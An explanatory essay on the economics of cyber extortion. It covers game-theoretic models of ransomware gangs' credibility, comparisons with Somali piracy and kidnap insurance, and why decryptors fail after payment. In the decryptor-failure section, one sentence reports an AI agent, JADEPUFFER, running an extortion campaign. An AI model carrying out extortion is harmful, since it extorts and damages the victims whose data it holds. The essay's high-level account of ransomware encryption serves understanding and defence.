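# Credibility, reputation and commitment in cyber extortion

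## How an extortionist's threats and promises become believable

Cyber extortion means demanding money, or some other concession, by threatening harm to a victim's computers or data. In its best-known form, the attacker uses malicious software called ransomware to encrypt the victim's files, then demands payment for the key. The attacker and victim are strangers, the attacker usually uses a false name, and no court will enforce a bargain between them. Many victims pay anyway. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) examined 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2023, using police files and the records of one incident response firm, and found that 119 of the victims had paid.

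Paying makes sense to a victim only if it believes that refusing will bring harm and that paying will stop it. An extortionist can fail to establish either belief, and reasons to believe the threat often don't support the promise.

### How ransomware works

Ransomware encrypts the files on a computer or across a network so that nobody can decrypt them without the right key. Public-key encryption makes this practical because it uses two linked keys, one that locks and one that unlocks. The program can carry the locking key into the victim's network while the attacker keeps the unlocking key. A victim without a working backup then depends on the attacker, who is supposed to respond to payment by sending a decryptor, the program and key that restore the files. According to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and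 National Crime Agency, criminals had the essential elements in place by 2013, when a strain called CryptoLocker combined strong public-key encryption with payment in cryptocurrency.

Backups weaken this business because a victim that can restore its own files doesn't need a key. Many attackers now use double extortion, in which they copy data out of the network (exfiltration) before encrypting it, then demand payment both for the decryptor and for not publishing what they took. Gunra, an operation that first appeared in 2025, works this way, according to the FBI's *#StopRansomware* (2026) advisory. Other criminals steal data without encrypting it. Stifel (2026), in *Testimony of Megan Stifel Online Scams Crypto Fraud and Digital Extortion*, described a general shift from locking systems to threatening the confidentiality of data.

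Few gangs do all the work themselves. In ransomware-as-a-service, the arrangement the NCSC sees most often, operators write the software and run the brand, while contractors called affiliates break into victims' networks for a share of the ransom. The operators typically give affiliates a web portal for building a new copy of the program, a channel for negotiating, and space on a leak site, where the gang names victims and publishes stolen data. The operators took about 45% of the ransom until shortly before the white paper appeared, but competition for affiliates has since pushed their share down. The operators whose name is on the ransom note may therefore know little about the break-in. When an affiliate of the LockBit gang attacked Royal Mail, the British postal company, the operators denied responsibility until they worked out which affiliate had done it.

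### Threats, promises and Schelling's kidnapper

Here, a threat is a statement that harm will follow if the victim refuses a demand, and a promise is a statement that harm will stop, or will not occur, if the victim meets it. Either is credible when the victim believes it because the extortionist can carry it out and would have reason to when the time comes. A gang's threat to publish stolen files may be credible even if nobody believes its promise to delete them.

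In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that threats are harder to make than they look because many involve acts the threatener would rather not perform. Once such a threat has failed, carrying it out would only leave him worse off. He therefore has to change or reveal his incentives so that the other side can see he would follow through. He might stake his reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or delegate the threat to an agent whose pay depends on doing the harm. Such arrangements, which remove or penalise the option of going back on one's word, are called commitment devices.

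Encryption makes an attacker's threat easier to believe, because the attacker does the damage before sending the ransom note and can carry out the threat by doing nothing. Publishing stolen data takes slightly more effort, and the attacker must actually have the data, which the victim may be unable to check. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) models that uncertainty as a signalling game, in which one side must infer a hidden fact from what the other chooses to show.

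Promises raise a different problem from threats, which Schelling illustrates with company law. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. A firm that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow or sign contracts, because nothing would hold it to its promises. A ransomware gang has the same problem, since its victims cannot sue it.

Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but neither of them can find a way to make the promise binding. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to a past act that would expose him to blackmail, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each would hold a secret over the other.

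In data extortion the roles are reversed. The gang leaves with damaging information and wants to sell its silence, but it has nothing to post as a bond. Schelling adds that people cannot always observe whether someone has kept a promise, as when a voter sells his vote in a secret ballot. The buyer may have to base payment on who wins the election, because he can see the result but not the vote. A victim who pays for deletion cannot see whether the data was deleted and has no comparable result to go by.

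Schelling's other suggestion for building trust is to divide a large bargain into small ones, so that neither side risks much at once. Decryption can be divided to a small extent. In one negotiation that Meurs and colleagues reproduce, the Akira gang invited its victim to upload two or three encrypted files for decryption. This proves that the gang has a working key, but not that it will hand the key over after payment. Deletion cannot be divided in the same way, because a gang that erases half of the files in one copy may have another copy elsewhere.

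### Why a one-off extortionist cannot sell a promise

Suppose a gang attacks once and then vanishes. The victim values its files at 300, the ransom is 100, and supplying a decryptor would cost the gang 5, because somebody has to match the payment to the victim, send the right key and help when files fail to open. Game theorists solve such a problem by backward induction, starting with the final decision and reasoning back to the first. They had already used this method to analyse kidnapping.

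The gang decides last, after it has received the 100. Helping the victim would then cost it 5 and gain it nothing, because no later victim will learn what it did. So the gang keeps the money and sends nothing. The victim can predict this and refuses to pay, since paying would mean losing the 100 as well as the files. Both sides end up worse off than if they had made an exchange at any price between 5 and 300.

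An attacker's promise is even less believable when it has also stolen data. Li and Liao (2021), in *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware*, solve a one-off game in which the attacker can also sell the stolen data. In its last move, the attacker sells whenever the market price exceeds the cost of finding a buyer, whether or not the victim has paid. Paying then gets the victim neither the files back nor the attacker's silence.

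*Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes reputation in the payoffs and reaches the matching result. When an attacker has almost no trust to gain or lose, the only equilibrium is for the victim to refuse and the attacker to destroy the files. If the trust at stake is worth more than the cost of releasing the files, the victim pays and the attacker decrypts them, provided that the ransom is below both the value of the data and what the victim can afford.

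### The repeated game

Reputation is what others expect of an actor because of its observed past conduct under a recognisable identity. It matters when the gang plans to attack again. Suppose the gang attacks a new victim in each period, and each victim pays a ransom R as long as the gang's reputation is good. Keeping its promise costs the gang c. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a payment due next period is worth today. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the gang will no longer be in business, so an extortionist near the end of its career has a low δ. Let q be the probability that victims notice a broken promise and permanently stop paying.

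A gang that keeps its word earns R − c from every future victim. Since δ + δ² + δ³ and so on adds up to δ/(1 − δ), that stream is worth δ(R − c)/(1 − δ) today. Cheating the present victim saves c at once and destroys the stream with probability q. The gang therefore keeps its word if

δq(R − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ c.

The same condition comes out for a gang that means to cheat every victim instead of just one.

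In a hypothetical case where R = 100, δ = 0.9 and a decryptor costs 5 to support, the gang's margin on each victim is 95. Its future business is worth nine times that margin, or 855, so it has reason to deliver as long as q is at least 5/855, or about 0.6%.

Now suppose that the gang promises to delete the stolen data, which it could sell for 30. Keeping the promise costs it that sale. A gang with a ruined name could still steal data and sell it for 30 per victim, so exposure would cost it 70 per victim instead of 100. The future income at risk is 9 × 70 = 630, so q has to reach 30/630, or about 4.8%, which is eight times the figure for the decryptor. If only one victim in four pays, roughly the share that Meurs and colleagues found, the income at risk falls to a quarter of that amount, and the thresholds rise to about 2.3% for the decryptor and 19% for deletion.

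Even these figures are not high, and the real q for decryption must be far above them. A victim that has bought a key tries it immediately, while its business is at a standstill and often with an incident response firm watching. If the files don't open, everyone involved learns within hours or days that the key failed and who is responsible.

A victim can't see whether a gang has kept or sold its data. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, the copy sits on a machine the victim will never inspect, and a private buyer has no reason to advertise the purchase. If the data surfaces years later, it may have come from the affiliate, who kept his own copy, or from another intruder. A broken promise also hurts the gang only if it becomes public and is attributed to the right name. Suppose that one resale in ten comes to light, that half of those become public, and that half of the public cases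 reach later victims under the gang's name. Then q is 2.5%, which is more than enough to protect the decryptor promise in the first example but about half of what the deletion promise needs.

Coveware, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs for their victims, drew the same distinction from its experience. Krebs on Security (2020) reported the company's argument that a decryption key, once delivered, "can't be taken away and does not degrade with time", whereas a criminal holding stolen data can demand another payment at any time. Coveware advised clients never to pay for the deletion of stolen data.

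The cases that Meurs and colleagues collected fit the prediction about decryptors quite well. Of the 119 victims that paid, 3 (2.5%) received no key and 8 (6.7%) received one that was late, partial or at first unusable. At least 9 (7.6%) faced re-extortion, a further demand after they had paid. The researchers attribute the low rates to the gangs' concern for their reputation, but warn that the true rates are probably higher because reporting was incomplete. In one case, a manufacturer paid about €22,000 in 2020 and received only one of the three keys it needed. It got the other two at no extra charge by pointing out that non-delivery would damage the attackers' reputation.

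None of the renewed demands concerned stolen data that the gang had failed to delete. This is weak evidence that gangs delete the data, because a gang that kept the files and never mentioned them again, or sold them quietly, would have produced the same record as one that erased everything.

### Telling one gang from another

The formula assumes that victims can tell which gang committed a breach. *Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) studies what happens as this becomes harder. In its model, a criminal meets a new victim each period. Victims differ in how much they value their files, and each decides whether to pay based on how likely they think they are to get the files back. The results depend on how victims form that belief.

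At one extreme, victims cannot tell strains of ransomware apart and judge all of them by a common average. A single criminal's conduct then has no effect on what the next victim believes, and Cartwright and Cartwright prove that he should never return files if returning them costs anything. At the other extreme, one failure destroys trust for ever. Here it is optimal to return files every time, so long as the criminal is patient enough, and he needs very little patience. With valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a cost of 0.01 for returning files, any discount factor above 0.02 will do. (Their condition has the same form as the one above, with detection certain and the future scaled down by the share of victims who would pay.)

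Real victims presumably learn some of what happened to others by asking around and searching online. Cartwright and Cartwright model this by letting each victim see what happened to the last n people who paid. If n is 1, a single breach ruins the criminal, so a patient criminal always returns the files. If n is very large, one breach barely changes the share of payers who got their files back, and they prove that always returning the files is then no longer the best policy.

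To see how much this matters, Cartwright and Cartwright simulated runs of 1,000 victims. With a cost of 0.01 and no discounting, profit rose steadily with the share of files returned. With a cost of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, never returning files was the most profitable course, except when victims looked at only the last two cases. The criminal in that run profits from victims who pay before word spreads. In the worked example above, the gang kept its promises at the same discount factor, largely because the example assumes that a breach, once noticed, ends all payments immediately. Cartwright and Cartwright regard a discount factor of 0.9 per victim as very short-sighted, and conclude that a criminal with a longer view would always return the files. In their simulations, cheating only occasionally brought no advantage.

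Their main model takes victims' beliefs as given and covers only the criminal's best strategy. An appendix lets those beliefs depend on what criminals do. Pessimism can then be self-fulfilling, because if no victim expects to get files back, no criminal gains by returning them. A gang that initially intended to return files could be stuck in this outcome.

A recognizable name lets victims judge a gang by its own record rather than by the average for all gangs. A gang that means to last needs a name that victims can look up after an attack, and it has a motive to drive out rivals who make that name less reliable. Weaker criminals have a motive to copy a trusted name and take the money without doing the work. Cartwright and Cartwright cite a 2018 survey in which about half of the victims who paid recovered their data, and they note that the figure could reflect a mix of gangs that always deliver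 and gangs that never do. A victim can tell which kind it is dealing with only if the gang's name is reliable.

The police therefore have to weigh the interests of current victims against those of future ones. Publicising a gang's failures, or casting doubt on its reliability, protects future victims by reducing the income that keeps the gang going. But if the gang does usually return files, the doubt also deters current victims who would have recovered theirs by paying.

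### When the stolen data has a buyer

Li and Liao examine how far an extortionist's threats and promises remain believable when the stolen data can itself earn money. They compare traditional ransomware, which only encrypts data, with ransomware that also threatens to publish it and ransomware that sells it. In their model, a victim's willingness to pay is the value of its files multiplied by the chance of getting them back, plus the loss from a leak multiplied by the chance that payment prevents one.

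A gang that only threatens to publish stolen data does best by carrying out its threats and keeping its promises. Publishing earns it nothing, so all its income depends on victims believing that it will release the data if they refuse to pay and keep it private if they pay. A gang that sells data, however, makes money each time it breaks its promise to keep the data private. Li and Liao conclude that a perfect reputation need not maximise such a gang's profit.

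Their simulation gives a rough idea of the effect, using 30 victims, a ransom of 50, and random values between 0 and 100 for the files and for the loss from a leak. The traditional gang earns 675 with a perfect reputation and nothing without one. The data-selling gang earns 1,155 with a perfect reputation and 1,018 without one, since it can still sell everything it stole. Reputation therefore accounts for only about an eighth of its profit, compared with all of the traditional gang's. The data-selling gang can earn more by being somewhat unreliable. If it returns files half of the time, its profit is about 1,045 when it never sells a paying victim's data and peaks at about 1,350 when it sells 40% of it. These figures come from a single random draw of 30 victims, so the exact location of the peak means little.

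Much of Li and Liao's analysis depends on their assumption that the market price of each victim's data equals the loss the victim would suffer from a leak. This seems to overstate what a gang could earn by selling the data. A company might pay a fortune to keep its internal quarrels private, for example, even if no stranger would buy the records. Without a buyer, the gang can only threaten to publish, and its best policy is to keep its word. Li and Liao also assume that victims know how often the gang sells data after payment and lower what they are willing to pay accordingly. This understates the gain from selling, because few real victims could know the gang's record, and a gang that sells in secret can collect the full ransom as well as the sale price.

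## Somali piracy and kidnap for ransom: how hostages came to be released reliably

A shipowner whose crew is held by pirates has much the same problem as a company whose files are locked, since both must pay first and trust a criminal to keep the bargain. Somali pirates nonetheless built a business by capturing merchant ships, anchoring them off coastal towns that no government effectively controlled, and usually releasing ship and crew once the owner had paid.

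### The CEC Future, from capture to release

On 7 November 2008, Somalis in fast boats fired on the CEC Future, a cargo ship in the Gulf of Aden, and boarded it with assault rifles and a rocket-propelled grenade. The ship belonged to the Danish company Clipper Group and had a crew of 13. These details come from a U.S. Department of Justice press release about one of the pirates, *Somali Sentenced to 25-Year Prison Term For Armed Piracy* (2011).

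Per Gullestrup, Clipper's chief executive, described the bargaining to The Washington Times (2009). The pirates made contact after three days and demanded $7 million. Clipper thought that eagerness would look like weakness, and offered $300,000 through an intermediary. The pirates were furious, but over the weekend they came down to $5 million. After three weeks of silence, they called to say that a crew member had suffered a heart attack. Clipper found out that the man had been talking to his wife at the time of the supposed attack, and Gullestrup felt that the failed trick had strengthened his position.

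On 2 January the pirates' negotiator, a courteous English speaker called Ali, rang Gullestrup at home. Gullestrup wanted proof that the crew were in good condition, and he wanted enough fuel on board to reach a safe port in Oman. The money would come by air, because the usual tugboat from Kenya could take two weeks. Ten days later the pirates agreed to line the crew up on deck, and then a container with the cash and a note-counting machine would come down by parachute.

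Clipper paid $1.7 million on 14 January, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *U.S. v. Ali* (2012). Once it had paid, the company had no hold over the pirates. About 30 of them came aboard to divide the money. Some had been awake for days on khat, a stimulant leaf, and the group fought over the shares for 30 hours, leaving traces of blood around the ship. Then they went ashore, and the CEC Future was free on 16 January, 71 days after its capture.

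Gullestrup had expected the pirates to leave the crew unhurt, because harming them would "shoot their business plan to hell".

### Ships, ransoms and hostages

The World Bank's *Pirate Trails*, a 2013 study carried out with Interpol and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, estimated that pirates off Somalia and the Horn of Africa collected between $339 million and $413 million in ransoms from April 2005 to December 2012. The World Bank put the number of ships hijacked in that period at 179. Its *Piracy in Somalia* summary lists 149 ships ransomed for $315 million to $385 million, or $2.1 million to $2.6 million each, and 82 to 97 casualties. Another World Bank count, reposted on NowComment, has 218 successful hijackings out of 1,068 attacks. The 149 ransomed ships were therefore between about two-thirds and five-sixths of those captured, depending on which total is right.

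These counts cover ships and money but not the share of crews freed after payment, so the evidence that release was normal is indirect. When pirates kept part of a crew after taking a ransom in 2011, shipping organisations called it a "fundamental change" to previous practice in a statement carried by Marine Link.

Risk Intelligence, a Danish research firm, calculated that the average captivity rose from three months in 2008 to 13 months in 2012, according to Marine Link's *Financial Aspects of Piracy Explained* (2013). gCaptain's *Cost of Somali Piracy Down Almost 50% As Attacks Fall* reported that at least 50 hostages were still in Somali hands in 2013, after almost three years on average. A long captivity may mean that nobody had paid, so it isn't by itself a broken promise.

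### Who ashore wanted the promise kept

The men who boarded a ship had little reason to care whether the next shipowner would trust pirates to release hostages. *Pirate Trails* puts their pay at $30,000 to $75,000 each, roughly 1 to 2.5% of an average ransom, and many could have retired or died before the next capture. Their financiers had more reason to care about future ransoms. In the most common arrangement, three to five investors or more bought shares in an expedition and divided the proceeds in proportion. Townspeople supplied food, drink and transport on credit, and the pirates recorded every item so that they could deduct it from the ransom. A gang that made shipowners less willing to pay would therefore have hurt its own creditors.

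Estimates of who got the money differ widely. *Pirate Trails* puts the financiers' share at 30 to 75% of each ransom. Global Policy's *The Pirates of Somalia*, a review of another World Bank report, puts the combined share of pirates and investors at 14%, with the other 86% going to officials, militia commanders, religious leaders and clan elders. The two estimates can't both be right for the same ransoms, but on either one, most of the money went to people who stayed ashore and could expect to profit from further hijackings.

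Those people could also protect a deal from other criminals. Anja Shortland, a political economist at King's College London, studied this with Federico Varese. She wrote for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, that pirates relied on local elites to keep a ship safe during the negotiations and after its release. An owner would be unlikely to pay one gang if another could seize the ship as it left.

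The negotiators were specialists with an interest in finishing the deal. Ali, whom Gullestrup took for a freelancer, kept $75,000 of the CEC Future ransom, according to Courthouse News. Pirates learned from one case to the next. A former pirate told Donohue, Pugh and Sabrie, in *Pirate Ransom Negotiations*, that after several captures his group knew which owners were able and willing to pay. De Groot, Rablen and Shortland analysed 179 hijackings in *Barrgh-gaining with Somali Pirates* and concluded that the size of a ransom depended partly on recent settlements, which served as a reference. This knowledge made it easier to agree on a price and showed pirates what a dependable trade was worth to them.

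### Lloyd's of London as a private regulator

Gullestrup complained to KPBS (2009) that clan elders met to exchange information while shipowners did not coordinate and bid up ransoms. Kidnap insurers had found a way to avoid this problem. Shortland argued in *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2016) that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, acts as a private regulator of the trade in hostages.

Insurers can sell kidnap cover only if hostages usually come home, and they can profit from it only if kidnappings stay rare and ransoms stay low. News of a large ransom draws more criminals into kidnapping. Yet each negotiator is tempted to overpay to end a case quickly, because most of the cost will fall on later victims and their insurers. Insurers could not solve this problem with a contract not to overpay. As Shortland explained in Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016),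 ransoms vary so much that nobody could prove a rival had overpaid.

Lloyd's avoids this problem by controlling information. About 20 firms, called syndicates, compete to sell kidnap insurance at Lloyd's, and they write or reinsure all such cover. They follow a common protocol and tell each other in confidence how their cases ended. A syndicate that breaks the rules risks exclusion, which would leave it without the other syndicates' case records and so unable to tell what to charge.

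The protocol also governs the bargaining. A consultant first confirms that the caller has a living hostage. A relative or another party without much money then speaks to the kidnappers, while the consultant advises. According to *Held to ransom* (Shortland, 2019), the most important rule is never to raise an offer in response to a threat, because the kidnappers would then repeat the threat and make it worse. The final price should leave the kidnappers with no economic profit.

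*The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (Conversable Economist, 2017) retells one of Shortland's cases, in which kidnappers demanded $1 million for the owner of a Mexican company and threatened to mutilate him. The consultant knew that earlier cases in the area had settled at around $100,000 and told the family that "we have yet to actually receive an ear". The victim's brother opened with $40,000 and raised the offer in ever smaller steps to suggest that the money was running out. After 16 days the victim's wife pawned her rings, which brought the total to $99,814, and the kidnappers accepted and released him.

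Insurers' records also give a kidnapper a reputation that he would otherwise lack. A family deals with him once, but the insurers and their consultants may deal with him again, and Shortland's *Kidnap* describes how they reward straightforward kidnappers and punish murderous ones in later negotiations. However, if a ransom only just covers a kidnapper's costs, the prospect of more such ransoms gives him little reason to protect his reputation. The arrangement may still work because releasing a hostage costs so little, and a gang that has its money can then stop paying for guards and food.

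About 98% of insured victims of criminal kidnappings come home safely, by Shortland's figures. In her comparison for The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation* (2018), the risk of death during negotiations was 2% with insurance and 9% without. Negotiators can't account for the whole gap, because insured victims tend to work for large firms that also buy security advice and can afford to pay. But kidnappers rarely know whether a hostage has insurance, so they probably aren't deliberately treating the insured better. If 98% come home safely, at most about 2% are killed or kept for good after payment. The 98% may still include hostages whose families had to pay a second ransom.

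Somalia was one of the places where the regime failed to keep ransoms down. Shortland blames a few very high ransoms for the surge in piracy there, and The Economist reported that the average payment for a ship doubled between 2009 and 2011. Pirates still released ships during this period, which suggests that their interest in the next ransom did more to secure release than the insurers' discipline did. By the logic of repeated games, high ransoms would even have helped, because they gave the pirates more to lose.

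### Selten's kidnapper

Repeated business explains why a kidnapper would keep a promise, but not how he gets a large ransom when a dead hostage is worth nothing to him. The economist Reinhard Selten addressed that question in 1977 with a six-stage game, which *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) later adapted to ransomware.

1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage.
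2. If he does, he demands a ransom D.
3. The family makes an offer B, which can be anything from nothing to D.
4. If the offer falls short, the kidnapper may kill the hostage in anger. The probability is a(1 − B/D), where a is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for how violent the family believes him to be.
5. If the hostage is still alive, the kidnapper either takes B and releases the hostage, or refuses it and kills.
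6. The police catch him with probability p. The family then recovers any ransom, and the kidnapper's punishment is harsher if he has killed.

The kidnapper does not control the killing in stage 4. The risk of it is a/2 when the offer is half of the demand and a when the offer is zero.

The solution again starts from the end. In stage 5 a calculating kidnapper accepts any offer that exceeds the cost of release, because killing earns him nothing. If calculation were all there was to him, the family could offer a token sum. Only the risk of an outburst in stage 4 makes a larger offer worthwhile. If the hostage's death would be a loss of W to the family, it pays the full demand as long as

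D ≤ [a/(1 + a)] × [W/(1 − p)].

The family pays a demand in full up to a certain limit. It offers only part of a demand somewhat above this limit, and nothing once the demand reaches [a/(1 − a)] × [W/(1 − p)]. The kidnapper earns most by demanding exactly the limit.

Suppose that W is 300, a is 0.5 and there is no chance of arrest. The kidnapper's best demand is then 100. If he asked for 200, the family would offer 50 and there would be a 37.5% chance that he killed the hostage before accepting it, so he could expect to earn only about 31. If the family thought him much calmer, with a at 0.1, his best demand would fall to about 27, and with a at zero he could get nothing.

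Both sides in the earlier cases were in effect arguing about the value of *a*. The false heart attack and the threat of mutilation were meant to make the hostages' position look more dangerous, and the consultant's remark about the ear was a reason to think it less dangerous.

The kidnapper thus gains from a temper he can't control, because it works as a commitment device. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that a ransomware criminal could get the same benefit by refusing all counter-offers. This would be a stronger commitment than the temper in Selten's formula. There, the demand can't exceed half of W when there is no risk of arrest, because an offer slightly below the demand brings only a small risk to the hostage. If victims believed they would lose their files over any shortfall, the criminal could demand nearly all of W.

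Selten's game takes the promise for granted, since the kidnapper can collect the ransom only by releasing the hostage. Cartwright and colleagues therefore added a version in which a criminal can keep the money and the files, and so save G, the cost of restoring them. Let X be his penalty if the police catch him after he has returned the files, and Z the penalty if he has destroyed them. Victims will refuse to pay, and the attack is pointless, if

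G > p(Z − X)/(1 − p).

For a kidnapper, the penalty for killing the hostage (Z) is normally well above the penalty for abduction alone (X), because courts punish murder more severely. With a one-in-ten chance of arrest, an extra penalty worth 90 would outweigh a gain from cheating (G) of up to 10. A ransomware criminal can expect much the same sentence whether or not the victim gets the files back. The extra penalty is then close to zero, and even the smallest saving from cheating is enough to destroy the victim's trust. That leaves reputation as the reason to deliver, which Cartwright and colleagues represent as a reduction in G. If cheating loses the criminal enough future business, G becomes negative and the criminal prefers to return the files.

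Cartwright and colleagues also considered the case where the criminal tries to return the files but fails, with probability b. His best demand falls in proportion, so a 20% failure rate would cut the 100 in the example to 80. A criminal therefore wants victims to expect destruction if they refuse and full recovery if they pay. They doubt that this reputation is easy to build, because a victim who writes online that the files are gone may not mention whether anyone paid. Kidnap insurers know whether a ransom was paid in every case they handle.

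### The Asphalt Venture and other failures

In September 2010, pirates seized the Asphalt Venture, a tanker with 15 crew, off Tanzania. They released the ship on 15 April 2011 for a ransom that Von Hoesslin (2011), an analyst at Risk Intelligence, put at $3.2 million to $5 million. The owners had paid for everyone's release, according to a statement by shipping organisations in Scoop's *Shipping group alarmed as pirates take ransom, keep hostages*, but the pirates took six officers and a seaman ashore.

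Hassan Farah, a pirate, told the Associated Press in an interview carried by The Journal that the pirates of Haradhere had decided together to keep their Indian hostages until India freed their colleagues. The Indian navy had arrested more than 100 Somali pirates. The Deccan Herald instead reported that the pirates were angry at receiving only $3.5 million and wanted more.

Figures that the Indian government gave to the Lok Sabha (2015), the lower house of parliament, show that all 15 men were Indian, not only the seven captives, as early reports assumed. The pirates had therefore let eight Indians go. This fits Farah's account less well, although seven hostages may have been enough to bargain with.

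If Farah was telling the truth, the case was an exception because the pirates wanted something the shipowner couldn't provide. Pirates usually gave up almost nothing by keeping their word once they had the money, but here they would have given up their best means of freeing more than 100 men. Breaking their word would damage trust in every gang along the coast, so the Haradhere pirates would bear only part of the harm. If the dispute was about money, the case was ordinary re-extortion, made easier because a crew can be split up.

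Breaches like this one did not become standard practice. Pirates captured another ship, the Fairchem Bogey, four months after this one, and all 21 of its Indian crew were free by January 2012. The seven men from the Asphalt Venture were not freed until 30 October 2014. The same government figures include two other ships, the Iceberg 1 and the Albedo, whose Indian crew were held for about three years or more. One fewer Indian crew member returned from each ship than the pirates had taken.

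### Why stolen data is different

When the Asphalt Venture's pirates kept seven men, the ship's master reported them missing, and the industry knew within days which pirates had broken their word. The chance that others notice a breach (q in the repeated-game condition) was therefore close to 1. The pirates also had to guard and feed the men for three and a half years.

Once pirates have released a ship and its crew, they can no longer threaten the owner unless they capture the ship again. A data thief who has kept a copy can still threaten the victim, who cannot check that every copy is gone the way a shipowner can check that the whole crew is free. Kidnap insurers' methods do not transfer easily to ransomware either. Participants in a workshop reported by Shortland in *Insurance as Crime Governance* agreed that kidnap negotiation protocols could not serve as a blueprint for ransomware.

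## From NotPetya to Colonial Pipeline: whether decryptors restore data after payment

Once a hijacked ship's crew comes home, the shipowner has received everything the pirates promised, but a company that receives a decryptor still has to find out how much of its network it can restore. The outcomes of four well-known attacks differed widely.

NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017, demanding $300 in bitcoin from each victim. Victims had to send the attackers an identification code, which in ordinary ransomware helps the gang find the right key. NotPetya's code was a random string unrelated to any key, so paying could not restore the files. The American and British governments later attributed the attack to the Russian military, which had no ransomware income to protect.

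WannaCry had struck a month earlier and infected hundreds of thousands of computers. Its operators could decrypt files, but they had trouble telling who had paid. The program was meant to give each victim a separate bitcoin address, but a bug made it show almost everyone the same three. To honour a payment, the operators would have had to work out by hand which machine it was for.

Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, shut its system down on 7 May 2021 after an attack by the DarkSide gang. According to the podcast Malicious Life, DarkSide received $4.4 million in bitcoin within hours and supplied a decryptor, and the pipeline resumed operations five days later. The decryptor worked, but so slowly that Colonial continued restoring systems from its own backups, so the quick restart is weak evidence that the decryptor helped.

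A week after that attack, the Conti gang encrypted the computers of Ireland's public health service. The government refused to pay. Within days the gang handed over a decryption key for free, while still threatening to publish patients' data. Even with the key, the health service took until September to decrypt its servers and restore nearly all its applications.

The repeated-game argument explains why a gang would want to send a working key, but it doesn't show that the gang can send one or that a key will be enough to restore the data.

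### How a decryptor can fail

According to Coveware's *Obscura Ransomware* (2025), programming errors, rather than gangs that take the money and disappear, cause most of the data loss among victims who pay.

Ransomware usually encrypts each file with its own new key, using a cipher that encrypts and decrypts with the same key because such ciphers are fast enough for large files. It then encrypts that key with the gang's public key and stores the result in the file's footer. The gang's private key can decrypt the file key, which then decrypts the contents. If the footer is missing or damaged, nobody can recover the file, even if the gang is willing to help.

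Obscura, a strain that Coveware analysed in 2025, never writes the footer for files larger than 1 GB. Victims are unlikely to discover this before paying, because the samples they send a gang for test decryption are almost always small.

Nitrogen has a fault in its version for ESXi, software that runs many virtual servers on one machine. Coveware's *Nitrogen Ransomware* (2026) reports that the program overwrites four bytes of the public key when it stores another value in memory, then encrypts every file with the damaged key. A public key is normally derived from a private key, but this one was created by accident, so nobody knows a private key that matches it. Sicarii, in January 2026, had the same result because it created a new key pair each time it ran and discarded the private key. JADEPUFFER, an AI agent that ran an extortion, also lost its key.

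VECT, a ransomware-as-a-service brand that appeared in December 2025, permanently damages files larger than 128 KB, which include almost any file worth paying for. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) traces the damage to how the program stores nonces, the random numbers that the cipher needs along with the key. The program encrypts four pieces of each large file with a different nonce for each, but it stores every nonce in the same place in memory, overwriting the previous one. Only the fourth nonce is written to disk, so nobody can decrypt the first three pieces.

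According to Check Point Research's breakdown, VECT encrypts only four pieces of each large file, each at most 32 KB, and three of them are unrecoverable. A file therefore loses at most 96 KB, so the largest files lose less than the first three quarters that Check Point says are unrecoverable in every large file. A large database may still be unusable, because the lost pieces include its beginning, where many programs keep the information they need to open a file. A specialist might salvage some of the rest without a key.

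These faults look like accidents, but a gang that knows about one and does nothing is cheating. The question of whether a gang knew arose with Onyx, which appeared in 2022. SC Media's *What to make of Onyx* reported that the researchers Jiří Vinopal and MalwareHunterTeam had found that the gang could not decrypt files over 2 MB. Onyx had based its program on Chaos, a ransomware-building kit with the same fault. Allan Liska of the security firm Recorded Future argued that if the gang knew about the problem and had not fixed it, it must intend to cheat its victims. Kurtis Minder, whose company GroupSense negotiates with gangs, could not see why any gang would do this, since it gives victims less reason to deal with it.

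Minder also said that when bargaining with a gang known for destroying files, he would point out that the ruined files are worth nothing to the victim and that the cost of rebuilding them should come off the ransom. Cartwright and colleagues likewise found that a criminal who often fails to return files has to ask for less. A gang therefore has a financial reason to fix its software, and Coveware says that gangs do read published analyses and correct the errors.

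But a gang may not learn of an error until victims have paid and complained. The fault in VECT's software dates back to its earliest known release. In April 2026 its leak site listed only two victims, so perhaps hardly anyone had tried to buy their files back. VECT had also invited every registered member of BreachForums, a criminal forum, to become an affiliate, so many more people could now promise victims a recovery that the software could not deliver.

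### Why recovery is slow even with the right key

Well-built ransomware can still do lasting damage. Files that were in use during the attack may be corrupt, and the program can crash while it is encrypting. Some attackers also delete more than they intended to. In late 2020, Coveware heard from several victims whose attackers had accidentally deleted whole clusters of servers, which a decryption key could not restore.

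Restoring a network may also require several decryption keys. Phobos, Dharma and CryLock create a separate key for each machine, according to the security firm Arete. A victim who pays can then find that some keys are missing, as the manufacturer in the study by Meurs and colleagues did.

Someone then has to run the decryptor on every affected machine and check the decrypted files. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* reports that recovery with a decryption key took an average of eight days in Coveware's cases, and calls decryption "slow and fragile". Coveware has its own specialists and tools for this work, so a victim without such help would probably take longer.

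### Coveware's figures

Coveware has published the most detailed figures on what payers get back. According to the company's *Ransom amounts rise 90% in Q1 as Ryuk increases* (2019), the figures come from a standard set of data it collects on every case it handles, rather than from a survey of victims. Coveware tracks how many payers receive a working decryption tool and how much of the encrypted data the tool recovers.

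| Quarter | Payers who received a working tool | Data recovered with the tool | Average data recovered per payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2018 | 93% | 95% | 88% |
| Q1 2019 | 96% | 93% | 89% |
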